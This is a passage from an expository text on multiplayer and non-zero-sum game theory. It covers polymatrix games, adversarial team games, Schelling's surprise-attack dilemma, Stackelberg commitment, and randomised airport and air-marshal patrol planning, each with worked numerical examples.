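Later work has looked for a goal that makes sense with many players. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a player in a symmetric game should aim for an equal share of the total, or C/n if n players divide C. This is 0 in the heads-or-tails game, and two opponents with a shared coin can prevent the third player from getting it. Any guarantee therefore requires restricting how the opponents play. For example, if they all use the same mixed strategy independently, copying it earns an equal share by symmetry. Ge and colleagues identify conditions that make the goal achievable and give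 learning rules that achieve it. In experiments on worst-case examples, their method secured an equal share where the general methods behind earlier multiplayer programs failed.

### Networks of two-player games

More of the two-player theory holds for some multiplayer games. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour in a network, using the same action in all of them, and earns the sum of the payoffs. Cai, Candogan and colleagues show in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that linear programming finds an equilibrium of any such game in which the players' payoffs add up to zero.

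The program chooses a strategy and a number wᵢ for each player i, minimizing the sum of the wᵢ. Each wᵢ must be at least as large as the payoff from every pure strategy of player i against the others' chosen strategies. The sum can't be negative, because each wᵢ is at least player i's payoff from the chosen strategies, and those payoffs add up to zero. It can equal zero exactly when every player is best-responding, which makes the strategies an equilibrium. The constraints are linear because each term in a player's payoff involves only one opponent. If a term depended on three players' actions, the constraints would contain products of two opponents' probabilities.

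The individual two-player games don't have to be zero-sum. In an example from Cai and colleagues, several evaders each choose an exit, and each inspector watches one of the exits in their own area. An evader who meets no inspector wins 1, and otherwise the inspector at that exit wins 1. The winnings always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting a constant makes the whole game zero-sum.

If all players learn with low regret, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, as they do with two players. But a player's payoff may differ between equilibria, and equilibrium strategies may not be minimax strategies.

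A chain of three players illustrates both differences. The first player always shows heads. The first wins 1 from the second if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the second plays the same game against the third. These are two of the equilibria:

| Second player | Third player | Payoffs to first, second, third |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | Heads | −1, 0, 1 |
| Fair coin | Heads | 0, 0, 0 |

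The third player's minimax strategy is to toss a fair coin, but no equilibrium includes it. If the third player tossed a coin, the second would show tails to win from the first, and the third would then do better by always showing heads.

Interchangeability fails if we close the chain into a ring, by giving the first player a choice and letting the third win 1 from the first when they match. Any player can now guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a coin. Since the payoffs add up to zero, every equilibrium must pay each player 0. The players are in equilibrium if all three show heads, or if all three show tails. But if the first player shows tails and the other two show heads, the third player loses 2, so this combination is not an equilibrium.

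*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends the theory to networks of games played over several rounds. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, a version of optimistic multiplicative weights brings the players' current strategies within ε of equilibrium after a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε. This result requires limits on how players influence the next state. If there is no last round, finding an equilibrium whose strategies depend only on the current state is PPAD-hard in general.

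Six-player poker doesn't split exactly into two-player games, but some guarantees may still hold when a game comes close to doing so. MacQueen and Wright (2023) use this idea in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* to study when strategies learned through self-play remain reliable against new opponents.

### Teams that cannot coordinate

Two teams with opposite interests can be treated as two players only to the extent that teammates can coordinate. If they can communicate freely, each team is in effect one player. Brown and Sandholm use this reasoning to classify Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, as a two-player zero-sum game when AI systems play it.

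*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes teammates who can exchange information during play, teammates who can only draw a joint plan at random beforehand, and teammates who can do neither. A better way to coordinate never lowers the payoff a team can guarantee itself. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) gives bridge partners and colluding poker players as examples of teammates who can plan together but can't talk during the game.

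In the earlier partners' game, both partners must make the call that the opponent didn't guess. A shared coin toss guarantees the team 1/2, while separate tosses guarantee only 1/4. Separate tosses are a team-maxmin equilibrium, the best the partners can guarantee without coordinating their random choices.

According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), a team-maxmin equilibrium has a unique value, and no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. Other equilibria can be much worse. If both partners always call heads and the opponent always guesses heads, the team wins nothing, but neither partner can improve the result alone. An algorithm that finds an arbitrary equilibrium may return this equilibrium.

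Finding even an arbitrary equilibrium isn't known to be easy. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved that the problem is complete for the class CLS when two teammates face one adversary. CLS lies inside PPAD, so the problem is no harder than finding an equilibrium of a general-sum game and may be easier.

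If both sides are teams without a shared source of randomness, the order in which they commit to their strategies matters, even though each member may randomise independently. Schulman and Vazirani (2017) measured the size of this effect in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*. In their main example, each member of two teams chooses heads or tails. If only one team is unanimous, it wins 1 from the other. If both are unanimous, they play matching pennies, and if neither is, the game is a draw.

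Suppose a team of two has to commit first, and its members toss separate fair coins. The coins both land heads a quarter of the time and both land tails a quarter of the time. The other team can reply with a unanimous choice that loses in only one of these two cases and wins the rest of the time, averaging 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The team that commits first can't do better with any other separate probabilities. Each team therefore averages 1/2 if it moves second and −1/2 if it moves first, a gap of 1. If its members shared a coin hidden from the other team, either team could guarantee 0.

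For teams of k members with two actions each, the largest possible gap is 2(1 − 2^(1−k)) if payoffs run from −1 to 1. This is 1.5 for teams of three and more than 1.99 for teams of ten, out of a conceivable maximum of 2. The largest gap grows with team size because members who randomize independently are less likely to all choose the same action in a larger team. These are worst cases, and Schulman and Vazirani leave open which ordinary features of a game would keep the gap small.

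### When enemies share an interest

Two opponents can also have partly common interests without any third player. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that pure conflict is a special case that even most wars don't fit, because there are usually outcomes that both sides want to avoid. One of his examples was the fear of surprise attack, in which each side may strike only because it expects the other to. With the row player's payoff first, the situation might look like this:

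| | Hold back | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| Strike | −2, −10 | −5, −5 |

A commander who assumes that the enemy is purely hostile looks only at the worst case in each row, which is −10 for holding back and −5 for striking, and so strikes. If both commanders reason this way, each side gets −5 when it could have had 0. Each commander's suspicion also appears justified, because the enemy did strike.

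Both sides holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both striking. A commander who maximises expected payoff should hold back if the chance that the enemy will strike is below 2/7, and strike if it is higher. Minimax reasoning does not take into account this probability or anything that might lower it, such as inspections or a credible promise. Both sides can gain here by reassuring each other, whereas neither could gain this way in a zero-sum game.

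Some conflicts with terrorists or criminals also contain common interests. Korzhyk and colleagues give the following payoffs for two possible targets of an attack:

| | Target 1, guarded | Target 1, unguarded | Target 2, guarded | Target 2, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For any fixed patrol plan, both sides could gain if the attacker switched from a sensitive, well-defended target to one that mattered little to the defender. An attacker may also care about publicity or the cost of an operation, which need not affect the defender equally.

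### Announcing a strategy first

Committing to a strategy in public gains nothing in a zero-sum game but can help in others.

Take a firm that can comply with a rule or cheat, and an inspector who can check or not. The inspector's payoff comes first:

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |
| Don't check | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the only equilibrium has the inspector checking 10% of the time and the firm cheating 20% of the time, and the inspector averages −2. If the inspector instead commits publicly to checking slightly more than 10% of the time, cheating earns the firm less than 0 on average, so it complies, and the inspector's average rises to about −0.1. The inspector checks almost as often as before, and the improvement comes entirely from the firm's response.

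The announcement has to bind the inspector. Once the firm complies, each check costs 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector would like to stop checking. A firm that expected this would go back to cheating. The commitment is easier to believe when the firm can observe the inspector's behaviour over a long period.

Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader, and the resulting solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium. For Nash equilibria, this is because the leader can always announce its equilibrium strategy, and a small adjustment to the probabilities can usually break any tie between the follower's best replies in the leader's favour.

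### Planning security patrols

Los Angeles airport has used software based on this idea since 2007, according to Korzhyk and colleagues. The program, ARMOR, randomises where police set up road checkpoints and which terminals they patrol with dogs.

ARMOR assumes that attackers watch the patrols, and Korzhyk and colleagues studied when the same plan also works against attackers who can't. In their model, guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts an attacker who strikes there. The defender's equilibrium plans are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best possible payoff. They are therefore minimax strategies of a zero-sum game in which the negatives of the attacker's payoffs replace the defender's own.

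The distinction matters in one of the paper's examples, where a single guard can protect one of three targets. The attacker gets 1 for escaping and 0 if caught, at any target. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing otherwise. If the defender assumes the attacker wants to minimise the defender's payoff, the best plan is to guard the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees an expected payoff of 6/11, or about 0.55.

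But this attacker only wants to escape, so they will choose the third target and get away 9/11 of the time. The defender could instead guard all three almost equally, with slightly less protection for the third. The attacker would still go there but would escape only about 2/3 of the time, which raises the defender's average payoff to nearly 1. By treating the attacker as purely hostile, the defender loses almost half of the payoff that was available.

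The best plan to announce is also an equilibrium plan if a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of that set. This holds at Los Angeles airport, where each unit covers one target at a time. It doesn't naturally hold for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours. Suppose one team of marshals can cover a pair of flights with these payoffs, or a different pair that the attacker would never choose:

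| | First flight, guarded | First flight, unguarded | Second flight, guarded | Second flight, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If the attacker can't observe the marshals, the team should always cover this pair, since guarding the other pair would be useless. The attacker then chooses the second flight, and the defender gets −2. If the attacker can observe them, the team should cover this pair only half the time. Both flights are then worth 3.5 to the attacker. Covering the pair slightly less often makes the first flight more attractive, and the defender gets about 9.5. If the marshals could guard the second flight alone, they could steer the attacker away from it without also having to protect the first.

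Such conflicts were very rare in the simulated games that Korzhyk and colleagues tested, even without the condition on patrols. They became much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. A defender may badly want to prevent an attack on a target even though guards would do little to limit the damage there. Placing visible guards at that target can still be worthwhile because they persuade the attacker to go elsewhere. Guards the attacker can't see are more useful at a target where they would reduce the damage.

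Even when the two plans agree, the defender has to estimate what each target is worth to the attacker, and the calculation assumes that the attacker responds optimally. Years of use at an airport can't easily confirm the estimate or the assumption, because attacks are so rare that several years without one would be likely under many patrol plans, including much worse ones.
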